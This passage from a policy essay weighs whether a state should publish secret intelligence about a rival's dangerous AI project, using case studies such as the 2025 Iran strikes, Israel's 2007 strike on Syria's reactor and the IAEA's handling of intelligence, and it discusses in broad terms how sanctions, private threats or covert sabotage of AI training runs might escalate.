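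Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with a model in which each listener has a belief about how often the accuser is right. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Russia is guilty, and believes the United States is right about such things only 30% of the time. The accusation should then lower the listener's estimate of Russia's guilt to 30%. In the earlier example, the public claim could only help State A, because its ally thought the claim might be uninformative but never took it as evidence of the opposite.

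Making the accusations also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, while trust in the ICC rose. Chaudoin and Lim conclude that the United States would do better to make its accusations through international organisations. They cite related findings from other researchers. People in Brazil, Sweden, China and Japan were generally more willing to support another country's use of force if the UN had approved it, and in Pakistan UN endorsements worked best on people who trusted the UN. Replies by an accused state usually reduce people's willingness to punish it, although a rebuttal from an international body can partly reverse this effect.

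Participants in the main experiment saw no proof. The results therefore show how much the messenger matters, but not whether satellite images or documents would have persuaded people who distrusted the United States. No court or agency has a reputation for judging accusations about AI, so State A could not rely on an institution's reputation as easily as Ukraine's supporters could rely on the ICC's.

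Acceptance by foreign governments can also save the coercing state a great deal of money. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. The wars also differed in their public evidence, since everyone had seen Iraq invade Kuwait in 1990.

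### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, aiming to destroy its nuclear programme, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The case is a useful test because international inspectors had supplied detailed evidence about Iran's uranium, while the claim that Iran had decided to build a bomb rested on secret intelligence.

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its member states that Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. The stockpile had grown by almost half since February. The agency marked the report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), "for official use only", but the Associated Press saw it, and Fortune (2025) published its main figures the same day.

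A second report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, including Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israel helped to expose that site in 2018, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a "secret atomic warehouse" there and called for inspectors to visit (Riemer, *First an Inch, then a Mile*, 2020). Independent inspectors later found traces of uranium at the site, which supported the formerly secret intelligence. However, the agency linked the three places to a programme that had lasted until the early 2000s, so the findings did not show what Iran's leaders were planning in 2025.

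Israel relied on a secret dossier when it went to war with Iran. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* reports that Israel claimed Iran had reached a "point of no return" and showed its material to the United States and other Western partners. NPR's *Israel and U.S. intelligence differ on status of Iran's nuclear program* reports that Netanyahu told the public the intelligence was clear but gave no specifics.

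American intelligence agencies had published the opposite conclusion in March, that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and its supreme leader had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel then told American officials about new Iranian research, including work on an explosive trigger. *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025) reported that the officials were not convinced the research showed a decision to build a bomb. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* says that the two countries' assessments drew on shared intelligence, and points to differences in their doctrines, assumptions and tolerance of risk. Sharing secret intelligence with an ally may therefore not bring the two governments any closer to agreement.

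President Trump bombed Iran anyway. When reporters reminded him of testimony by his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, he answered "I don't care what she said". According to PolitiFact, his spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, argued on 19 June that Iran had everything it needed for a weapon and that "all they need is a decision from the Supreme leader", which in effect conceded that Iran had not yet made that decision. Her argument rested on Iran's capability, and the inspectors' figures helped her there, but she also said that Iran could finish a weapon in a couple of weeks. According to CBS News, an intelligence summary from the weekend of the strikes estimated that this would take months, and still found no decision to rush for a bomb.

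### Did the evidence change anyone's mind?

The inspectors' reports had some effect on governments. On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. But the resolution did not call for an attack, and reactions to the strikes mostly followed existing loyalties. The G7's leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attacks. Iran's foreign minister called the American strikes "a grave and unprecedented violation" of international law.

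Governments could accept the uranium figures and still draw opposite conclusions. Israel took a larger stockpile to mean it had less time to act. Gharibabadi said there was no cause for concern while inspectors were watching, and American analysts thought the stockpile was consistent with Iran not having decided to build a bomb.

An earlier Israeli disclosure also seems to have helped people who were already persuaded. In April 2018 Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli spies had taken from Iran's nuclear archive, shortly before Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal. Riemer cites this as an example of how disclosure can influence international decisions. But Trump had attacked the deal since his 2016 campaign, while Britain, France and Germany saw the same documents and stayed in it. Riemer also warns that politicians may use intelligence for their own ends, and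 Netanyahu revealed more alleged nuclear sites about a week before an Israeli election in 2019.

The public record still does not show whether Iran had decided to build a bomb in 2025. Intelligence services have since shown that they can find people more easily than they can learn what those people intend. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA had reportedly located Iran's supreme leader with "high fidelity" before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the attack killed him. IBTimes UK's *Defense Officials Undercut 'Imminent Threat' Narrative* reports that American intelligence undermined two of the White House's main public arguments for that war, including Trump's claim that Iran would soon have missiles able to reach the United States.

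The strikes also damaged the best source of public evidence, the IAEA's inspections. In May 2025 the IAEA could still report a figure for Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, although it had already lost its continuous record of centrifuge production and uranium stocks after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment. When the bombing began in June, the IAEA stopped all inspections on the ground and had to track the damage through commercial satellite images. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, American and Israeli officials then gave different estimates of how far the strikes had set Iran back, from the Pentagon's "one to two years" to the Israel Atomic Energy Commission's "many years". In 2026 inspectors were still asking for access, and the fate of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained unclear, according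 to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

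## Does publishing the evidence make escalation more or less likely?

When State A publishes its evidence against State B's company, the audience includes State A's own voters and allies, State B's leaders and public, and every other government with an AI programme. Some of these readers may restrain the two states, and others may push them towards conflict. No government is publicly known to have published such evidence and then attacked an AI project, so the best guides are theories of crisis bargaining and a few cases involving reactors and missiles.

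### How publicity can calm a crisis

Publishing the evidence can protect an innocent target. In 1998 American intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Newspapers reported the suspicion, and after months of negotiation North Korea let an American team inspect the site. In May 1999 the team found a large complex of empty tunnels, unsuitable for the kind of reactor the analysts had feared. North Korea could answer the charge because it knew which site the Americans meant.

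Specific evidence also makes a demand clearer. If State A names the experiment it objects to, State B knows what to stop and can see that its whole AI industry is not the target. Allies who have examined the evidence may support a demand for inspections but oppose an attack, which gives State A a reason to wait.

Publishing the evidence may also have a longer-term benefit. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, explains that much research on international rules holds that exposing cheats reassures everyone else. States that expect to hear about violations have less reason to arm themselves out of unfounded suspicion.

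An AI company would find it harder than North Korea did to prove its innocence. Inspectors can check a tunnel by walking through it, but to show that it isn't running a dangerous experiment, the company might have to give them access to its computers and code, which they could copy.

### How it can inflame one

A leader who has shown voters alarming documents will struggle to do nothing if the rival refuses to stop. The rival's leader may find it just as hard to back down, because everyone would see stopping as surrender. Exposure can also create resentment that outweighs the pressure. When the United States publicly opposed Brazil's nuclear programme in the 1970s, a Brazilian diplomat promised to resist "any and all US pressures". According to Carnegie and Carson, American pressure made Brazil and Argentina so angry that they overcame their differences and cooperated on nuclear technology.

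Publishing the evidence may lead other governments to speed up their own AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* opposes a race but concedes that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. Published proof that State B is about to start an intelligence recursion would make other states more certain that State B will race, even if State A published it to slow AI development.

Some might consider war instead. The same paper lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, and describes it as particularly plausible if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If State A publishes its file to win support for sanctions, State C, which has many missiles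 but few skilled hackers, might treat the file as a reason to strike.

### Fearon and audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) gives the best-known theory of why leaders find it hard to back down in public. In its model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage, called audience costs, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have a reason to back down early, and those who continue show that they may be willing to fight. Each side learns what the other really wants, which can prevent a war that neither intended.

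The same audience costs can also cause a war. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, explain that a leader can stake so much prestige on a threat that fighting becomes better than retreat, even over something that was not worth a war at the start. If both leaders reach this point before either learns which of them is more determined, they fight. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, compared how much public approval presidents lose by backing down and by fighting, and concluded that audience costs can be large enough for a president to prefer a war that the country will not win.

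Fearon's theory assumes that leaders are willing to make it hard for themselves to back down, that voters punish leaders simply for failing to carry out a threat, and that foreign opponents understand this. Snyder and Borghard looked for these audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually left themselves loopholes, such as warnings of unspecified "grave consequences". Voters cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept a promise, and Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for an empty threat. They acknowledge that leaders who expect heavy audience costs may avoid bluffing, so the costs that matter most could be missing from the historical record.

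This debate is about threats, and a government can publish evidence without making one. But if voters care mainly about the policy itself, evidence could put more pressure on a leader to act than a threat would. Voters who have read the engineer's schedule and find it credible may demand action even if their leader has promised nothing. Evidence can also make it easier for a leader to back down. If inspectors find that State B's company has postponed its experiment, State A's leader can cite that finding as a reason to drop the matter.

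### Kurizaki and private threats

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) assumes that the target's leader faces a domestic audience too. A public threat is more credible than a private one, but it is harder to obey because a leader who yields to it looks weak at home. In the model, a private threat can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose State A demands that State B stop a training run, and assigns each outcome a value in the same invented units.

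| Cost | Private demand | Public demand |
|---|---|---|
| To State A, of dropping the demand | 4 | 12 |
| To State B, of stopping the run | 6 (5 for the lost run, 1 for loss of face) | 12 (5 for the lost run, 7 for loss of face) |
| To each state, of a conflict | 10 | 10 |

If the demand is public, State A would rather fight than drop it, so the threat is credible. But State B would also rather fight than give in, so they fight. If the demand is private, State A is bluffing, but State B does not know what State A stands to lose. If State B thinks State A is more than 60% likely to attack, its expected loss from refusing is more than 6, so it stops the run.

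The answer changes if giving in is less humiliating. If State B's public loss of face were 3 instead of 7, its total loss from stopping would be 8, and it would give in to the public threat without a fight. State A could reduce this loss of face by asking for something that State B's leaders can present as their own safety decision.

Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was prepared to take the disputed land by force if arbitration failed. The British member of the tribunal then sided with the Americans.

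The argument depends on keeping the secret. Carnegie and Carson mention a secret 1975 agreement for Brazil to give up an order for German plutonium-extraction plants in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil cancelled the agreement after it leaked to the American press. Kurizaki's argument also matters less for a leader who has little to fear from the public.

Leaders may not dismiss private messages as readily as Fearon's theory suggests. Katagiri and Min, in *Public and Private Signals*, analysed over 18,000 American documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that officials had more trouble picking out the real message in public statements than in private ones. Private statements also had more influence on the White House's view of Soviet resolve, though actions mattered more than either. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, shows that when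 two sides are bargaining over more than one issue, a message can change an opponent's mind even if the sender gives up nothing to send it. American and Chinese leaders are usually in that position, since they argue about trade and Taiwan as well as AI.

### Carson and hidden clashes

Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) extends the argument from threats to fighting. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American intelligence knew, but neither government told the public. Carson calls this collusion, though according to a review in Lawfare, he mostly means tacit cooperation, not an explicit agreement.

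H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* gives two reasons why hiding a clash can limit it. Hawkish citizens and politicians cannot demand a stronger response to something they have not heard about. A state that acts covertly also signals that it intends to limit its involvement. In an interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson says the adversaries shared a fear of unwanted escalation.

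Carson assumes that both governments want to avoid a bigger war and that each can see roughly what the other is doing. He accepts that governments also hide military action for other reasons, such as surprising the enemy or avoiding opposition from voters who want peace. Silence by itself is therefore weak evidence of restraint. In a democracy, silence also prevents voters from holding leaders to account for a war they do not know about.

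### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear reactor but did not publicly acknowledge the strike, hoping that its silence would keep Syria from retaliating. Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* reports that in 2006 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained photographs from inside a building in the desert near the Euphrates. The Mossad's chief, Meir Dagan, showed them to American officials in April 2007, and a CIA team confirmed that the building contained a reactor.

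American officials later described the evidence in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Nothing visible from above identified the building as a reactor, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide its shape. The officials were highly confident that it was a reactor, built with North Korean help. They believed it was meant for weapons, but had low confidence in that judgement because they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a plant for extracting plutonium.

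Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush answered in July that he would have to tell Congress the intelligence came from Israel, and Olmert refused to let him. Israeli officials also opposed a diplomatic approach because they feared that once Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, knew they had found the reactor, he would surround it with air defences or even put a kindergarten next to it.

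In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew about a Syrian reactor. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, had wanted to move more slowly, but the cabinet decided it could not wait, because a news story would have warned Assad. Just after midnight on 6 September, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor.

Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, reports that the briefing before the strike told those involved not to attribute it to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Assad had broken his commitments to the IAEA by building the reactor in secret, and Israeli officials expected him to prefer keeping the whole affair quiet as long as Israel did not boast about it. Olmert told Bush that he wanted "total secrecy" to avoid backing Assad into a corner. The Jerusalem Post reports that Olmert also sent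 Assad a private message through the Turkish prime minister that amounted to a warning not to build another reactor.

Syria first said its forces had driven the planes away. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate. So Syria openly blamed Israel for the raid but hid what the raid had destroyed. On 10 October Syria blew up the remains of the reactor building and buried them.

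| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Syria said that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions in the desert |
| October 2007 | Israel's military censor let journalists report an Israeli strike in Syria, but not the target |
| April 2008 | American officials released photographs and a video about the reactor |
| 2011 | The IAEA concluded that the site was "very likely" a reactor |
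| March 2018 | Israel confirmed that it had carried out the strike |

The United States had stayed silent for over seven months. At the briefing in April 2008, an official said that if the story had come out and insiders had confirmed it, "Syria would feel great pressure to retaliate". The official said this risk had receded by April, and publicity could help in dealing with North Korea, Iran and Syria itself. Israel waited more than ten years. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's strike on Syria's nuclear plant*, the censor allowed publication because of a Supreme Court ruling, after months of delay caused partly by fear that Syria might still respond.

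Officials had other reasons for silence. Ynetnews reports that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to protect nuclear talks with North Korea, while Vice President Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project. The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) attributes the eventual release partly to pressure from Congress.

Syria never retaliated, but that does not prove silence was the reason. Assad also faced a stronger army, which had quietly prepared for war over the summer. The CIA's analysts had predicted he would start an all-out war if the United States bombed the reactor. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, later said that Dagan had been right to expect restraint, according to Ynetnews. The outcome does not show which prediction would have been right if the attacker had announced the strike.

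The secret was also poorly kept. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* says the story emerged chiefly through leaks from American and Israeli officials. If silence helped, it was because no government officially confirmed what newspapers were already reporting, so Assad could keep denying it. But silence was bad for everyone else, because international inspectors did not reach the site until June 2008, eight months after Syria had blown up the remains.

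### When publicity weakens the rules

Carnegie and Carson studied whether exposing one state's violation encourages others to commit their own, and they describe two ways this can happen. Under the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that others are breaking a rule and expects less disgrace if it does the same. Under the threat mechanism, a government learns that a neighbour or enemy is arming, so it arms itself for protection.

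In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer knows about a violation, but another state does not. The enforcer should publish what it knows unless the violator would not stop and the other state would respond by breaking the rules too. Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programmes.

| | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
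|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others would follow | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Concealed: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

By 1969 the American government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or build their own weapons, and that countries further away would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September President Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, agreed to keep the weapons secret. The *New York Times* reported their existence the following year, but American officials hoped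 that enough doubt would remain to discourage others.

South Korea was much easier to influence. It depended on the United States for trade, loans and protection, and received $225 million a year in military aid. The Americans quietly warned countries that might sell it nuclear equipment, and leaked the story to newspapers instead of accusing their ally openly. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

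The results fit the theory well, although Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that other motives could also explain the silence over Pakistan. But they count private warnings to other governments as publicity, so not all eight of their publicised cases involved open accusation. The documents they use are also better evidence of what American officials feared than of what other states would have done.

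Hiding violations can also weaken the rules. If states know that the enforcer sometimes does this, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may start to arm against programmes that do not exist.

### Exposing Hezbollah's missile sites

Publishing secret intelligence can also put pressure on an enemy by itself. Riemer and Sobelman (2019) describe in *Coercive Disclosure* how Israel began to use its intelligence this way. In 2011 Israeli officials gave the *Washington Post* a map of about 950 installations belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. Israel would have bombed many of them in a war.

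From 2017 Israel used this method against Hezbollah's attempt to make precision-guided missiles in Lebanon. Hezbollah had threatened severe retaliation for any attack there, so publishing intelligence was a way to act without bombing. In September 2018 Prime Minister Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of three alleged missile sites in Beirut. A few days later Lebanon's foreign minister took foreign ambassadors around the area to show them there were no missiles.

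A senior Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah had cleared the sites within days. If so, the ambassadors' tour proved little, since they would have found no missiles whether Netanyahu was right or wrong. The disclosure disrupted the project for a while, but Hezbollah found new sites and continued. Israel also had limited success in persuading other countries to pressure Hezbollah and Iran.

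Israel had been bombing military equipment in southern Syria for years when, in 2018 and 2019, it also published names, photographs and maps of a Hezbollah network near the border. The ongoing attacks made the threat behind the disclosures more believable, but they also make it hard to tell how much the disclosures themselves achieved.

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. In *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2023) count Turkey's response as a coercive campaign against both Saudi Arabia and the United States. President Erdogan announced that officials from five countries had listened to recordings related to the killing. But Riemer and Sobelman note that Turkey never published the audio, so only governments could examine the evidence.

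None of these disclosures led to a war. But Riemer and Sobelman, veterans of Israeli military intelligence, warn that a state that reveals what it knows may be unable to use it later. An AI company could not move a large data centre within days, the way Hezbollah moved its equipment, but it could copy its software to other computers and find out who had been talking to spies.

### Threatening an AI project

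A threat works only if State B hears it, but nobody else needs to. State A could announce in general terms which experiments it will not tolerate, then show State B its evidence in private. If State B refuses to respond, State A can still publish the evidence later, whereas it cannot take back evidence it has already published.

Under Carnegie and Carson's model, keeping the evidence secret is also the better choice here if the rival is powerful. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to abandon an important AI project because another country exposed it, and other states might well speed up their own projects in response. American officials hid evidence of Israel's nuclear weapons under the same conditions. Any international rule against dangerous AI projects would also be new, and Carnegie and Carson suggest that rules may be most fragile in their early years.

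A private threat might still fail. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from RAND researchers, who point out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having it sabotaged. The threatened state therefore has little reason to obey, and even less if everyone would see it give in. State A could improve its chances by demanding something less than a complete halt, such as the return of human supervisors.

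But if State A is wrong, a private threat gives allies and independent experts no chance to point that out. Only State B can correct the mistake, and State A may not believe State B.

### Sanctioning an AI project

A government cannot easily keep sanctions secret, because companies need to know whom they may not trade with. The target therefore suffers public humiliation whether or not it sees any evidence. When American officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions and showed almost no proof, the Chinese government still promised to retaliate if the measures did serious harm.

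Publishing evidence can at least help the target see how to get the sanctions lifted. If State A publishes records showing that a company obtained banned chips through a particular dealer, the company can dispute the records or return the chips. State A and the company's government can then treat the matter as a problem with one company. State A would have less room to compromise if it told its voters that the company threatened human survival, because it could hardly lift the sanctions while the company was still operating.

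Publishing evidence probably makes sanctions less likely to escalate if the charge is narrow and the target can fix the problem. This is an inference from bargaining theory, not a measured result. Publishing good evidence can also fail to deter the target, as happened with Russia after the Ukraine disclosures.

### Sabotaging an AI project

If State A publishes its evidence and State B's training run then fails, State A will be the obvious suspect. State B's leaders will have to respond in front of a public that knows about both the accusation and the damage. The Syrian case suggests that State A's silence could let them avoid responding, but only if they want to.

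Assad had a strong reason to keep quiet, because he had been hiding an illicit reactor. A company training an AI system legally would not have that reason, and might win sympathy by announcing the attack. It might still prefer silence to avoid alarming customers and investors. But if its shares trade in the United States, the rules generally require it to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

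The method of sabotage also affects how easy it is to detect. Commercial satellites would soon photograph a data centre hit by missiles, but a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary technical failure, and even the company's own engineers may be unsure what happened.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, is a closer parallel than the bombing in Syria. The United States and Israel, widely believed to be responsible, never officially admitted it, and Iran played down the damage. Iran did not respond with military force, and deniability may have limited its response. But American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on American banks, which may have been retaliation for Stuxnet.

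Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter AI projects even if nobody knows who did it, because developers will expect more of the same. But State B still has to work out that its own conduct prompted the damage, and if it guesses wrong about who was responsible, it may retaliate against the wrong country. Olmert's private message to Assad avoided this problem. State A could likewise say nothing in public while telling State B's leaders exactly what it objected to.

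The idea that publicity suits sanctions and silence suits sabotage is therefore partly right, but it is hard to act on for a state that wants to use both. If State A first publishes its evidence to win support for sanctions, it cannot plausibly deny sabotaging the same company a few months later. If it keeps its evidence secret in case it needs sabotage, its sanctions will be harder to justify.

Secrecy also makes sabotage more tempting. A government that expects no public argument and little retaliation may attack on weaker evidence, and its allies will have no chance to object. If secrecy halved the chance that each act of sabotage would start a war but tripled the number of acts, the total risk of war would rise by about half.

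## Can secret intelligence be tested without being published?

State A can have its evidence tested without publishing it. It could show the evidence to a few people who agree to keep it secret, and those people could then tell everyone else whether it holds up.

### What the target learns

John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, sometimes carried messages to Russia that drew on declassified intelligence. He believed the messages occasionally slowed something the Americans objected to. But he told The Cipher Brief that once opponents understand what you know, they can start to work out how you know it. He knew that declassified intelligence had helped at least one country, not Russia, carry out a later deception on the same issue.

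McLaughlin did not name the country or the issue, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the damage was. He spoke of the "passage" of intelligence, which suggests that American officials had given it to the other government privately. State A would run the same risk if it showed its evidence only to State B as part of a private threat.

Careful vetting does not remove the danger. Jones points out that every declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is secretly watching, and the target can then tighten its security. William Burns, then the CIA's director, expected the practice to continue only if it remained "the exception, not the rule".

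How a target responds to published intelligence depends on the source. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, explain that people who learn a call was intercepted will change how they communicate, while a human source may go to prison or die. The target may also destroy the evidence. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who had mass graves destroyed and the remains scattered.

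Disclosure does little harm if the target already knows about the method or cannot do anything about it. This is roughly true of a satellite photograph of a large data centre. The company knows that satellites pass overhead, it cannot move the building, and State A can take another picture next week.

A source inside the company is much harder to replace. Suppose 40 employees have seen the schedule and 15 have seen a safety memo that the same engineer passed on, but only three have seen both. If State A publishes both documents, the company has three suspects. If the engineer is then identified, State A would have to recruit a replacement from a small group of experts who have just watched a colleague being arrested.

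State A could remove the revealing details before publishing (intelligence officers call this scrubbing), but Carnegie and Carson note that others need those details to check the claim.

### Who could check it instead?

The table compares five ways to test secret evidence without publishing it.

| Method | Who checks | What they see | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Allied intelligence analysts | Reports and some documents, usually without the source's name | The documents, and the allies' judgement of them |
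| Confidential submission | Technical staff at an international body | Whatever the accuser hands over, plus the body's own records | That the material is genuine and the staff are impartial |
| Review by cleared outsiders | Scientists, retired judges or others with security clearance | Up to the whole file, including doubts about the source | The choice of reviewers, and anything they leave out of their public report |
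| Closed court hearing | Judges, and sometimes a cleared lawyer acting for the accused | The evidence that one side relies on | The judges' reading of the secret part |
| Tip that guides a search | Inspectors, prosecutors or journalists | Where to look, and then whatever they find | How the searchers knew where to look, which may not matter if they find something they can show |

Private briefings are the quickest way to test secret intelligence without publishing it. Nick Fishwick, a former senior member of the British Foreign Office, told The Cipher Brief that sharing assessments with allies has to be a good thing, and assumed they would be too general to endanger sources. But an ally that sees only a general assessment cannot do much to test it. Allies could not have discovered from such a briefing that an engineer had made up his story about Iraq's mobile weapons factories.

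A government may also need to persuade countries other than the allies it trusts most. Carnegie and Carson give the example of American leaders who would show raw intelligence on a nuclear programme to Britain and Australia but also need votes from Ghana and Estonia. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem in the 1990s. A former inspector writes on ZNetwork that the CIA ran an intelligence "gateway" for them in Bahrain but opened it to only four countries. This caused friction within the teams and concern about American influence over them.

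Outsiders with security clearances can examine an intelligence service's mistakes more thoroughly than an ally can. The commission that President Bush appointed after the invasion of Iraq read classified files and published a long account of how the analysts had gone wrong. But it reported two years after the war began, and its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence.

State A could appoint a similar panel before it acted. The members would need to understand how companies train large AI models, and many people with that knowledge work for companies that would gain or lose from the decision. Such a panel might reassure State A's own voters, since Americans in one experiment responded better to independent experts than to intelligence agencies. A neutral government would want to know who had chosen the experts. State A could let that government nominate some of them,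 but it would then have to trust those nominees with its source.

Courts can question both the evidence and the people who present it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia at first struggled to get intelligence from the United States. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how the tribunal heard more witnesses in closed hearings and let prosecutors use intelligence only as a lead to other evidence. The United States then disclosed information that helped prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

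Some countries also let a cleared lawyer, known as a special advocate, see the secret evidence and argue for the accused. Once the lawyer has seen the evidence, they usually cannot discuss it with the accused. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the company's engineers may be the only people who could say that the schedule was out of date. As with EU sanctions, judges normally become involved after a government has acted.

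### Secret files at the IAEA

An international body could test intelligence for many governments at once. Carnegie and Carson describe a body that receives the material, restricts access to it, has its experts compare it with other information, and then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. They estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential.

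The IAEA has long experience of testing secret intelligence without publishing it. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) traces the agency's growing use of outside information to the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. Most of this information is open-source, but some comes from intelligence services. A government may deliberately degrade its photographs before sharing them, which makes it harder for the agency to authenticate them.

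In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested whether governments share more intelligence when it is better protected. They collected new data on disclosures to the IAEA and examined the full set of nuclear proliferation cases, comparing the periods before and after the agency improved its ability to keep intelligence secret. After the improvement, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

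The results fit the theory, but a comparison over time can't rule out other explanations. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. The end of the Cold War could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence, and the shock over Iraq gave them another reason to do so. The count of suspected facilities includes only those that somebody noticed, so a lower count could partly mean that states had become better at hiding them. Nobody can count the intelligence that governments withheld, and Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report their rivals and protect their friends.

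### Can the accused answer?

Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, quotes two former agency officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley. A government usually gives its documents to a senior IAEA official or presents them at a closed briefing in its embassy. Rauf and Kelley complain that there is no transparent process for confirming that the material is authentic, and no established way to share it with the accused state or the agency's governing board.

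Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), insisted that the agency "does not take any information at face value", according to Crisis Group. His predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had shown in 2003 that the IAEA could reject intelligence from a powerful member. But outsiders have trouble checking Amano's assurance. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* found that the agency had no formal system for requesting its records, even very old ones.

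The lack of a process mattered because the agency's conclusions had consequences. In November 2011 it published an assessment of Iran's past weapons work that relied partly on intelligence from member states. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, says this assessment persuaded EU governments to adopt harsh sanctions. He also says Iran never saw all of the material. He suspects some of it may have been forged, though he concedes there is no proof. If Iran had seen the documents, it could have pointed out errors, but it might also have identified who supplied them.

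Rauf and Kelley prefer the rules of the organisations that oversee the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, under which an accusing state presents its evidence to an executive council and the accused state replies. Russia went further in 2014, demanding that the IAEA disclose the origin of any information it had not collected itself and defend that information in open discussion. Many intelligence services would stop giving the agency information under that rule, and Russian officials, who often defend accused states, presumably knew this.

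### Tips that lead to evidence

A secret tip can lead to evidence that others can examine without trusting the spy. For example, inspectors found traces of uranium at Turquzabad after a tip from Israel, and those traces are evidence of nuclear material whether or not the Israelis were honest about everything else.

A much larger collection of leads came from a raid in Tehran in January 2018, when Israeli agents took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive. FDD (2019), an American think tank strongly critical of Iran's government, reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine. It urged the IAEA to inspect the sites named in the files. To visit a site, inspectors need its address but not an account of how Israel got into the archive.

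Searches can also clear a suspect. Before the invasion of Iraq, some vehicles that were probably water trucks alarmed American officials. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors had already seen them up close.

This method works less well when the accused has time to prepare. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) writes that Iran tried to clean up sites that interested the IAEA and gave inspectors false information. The agency called its questions about two of the sites "no longer outstanding", but said this did not mean it had resolved them.

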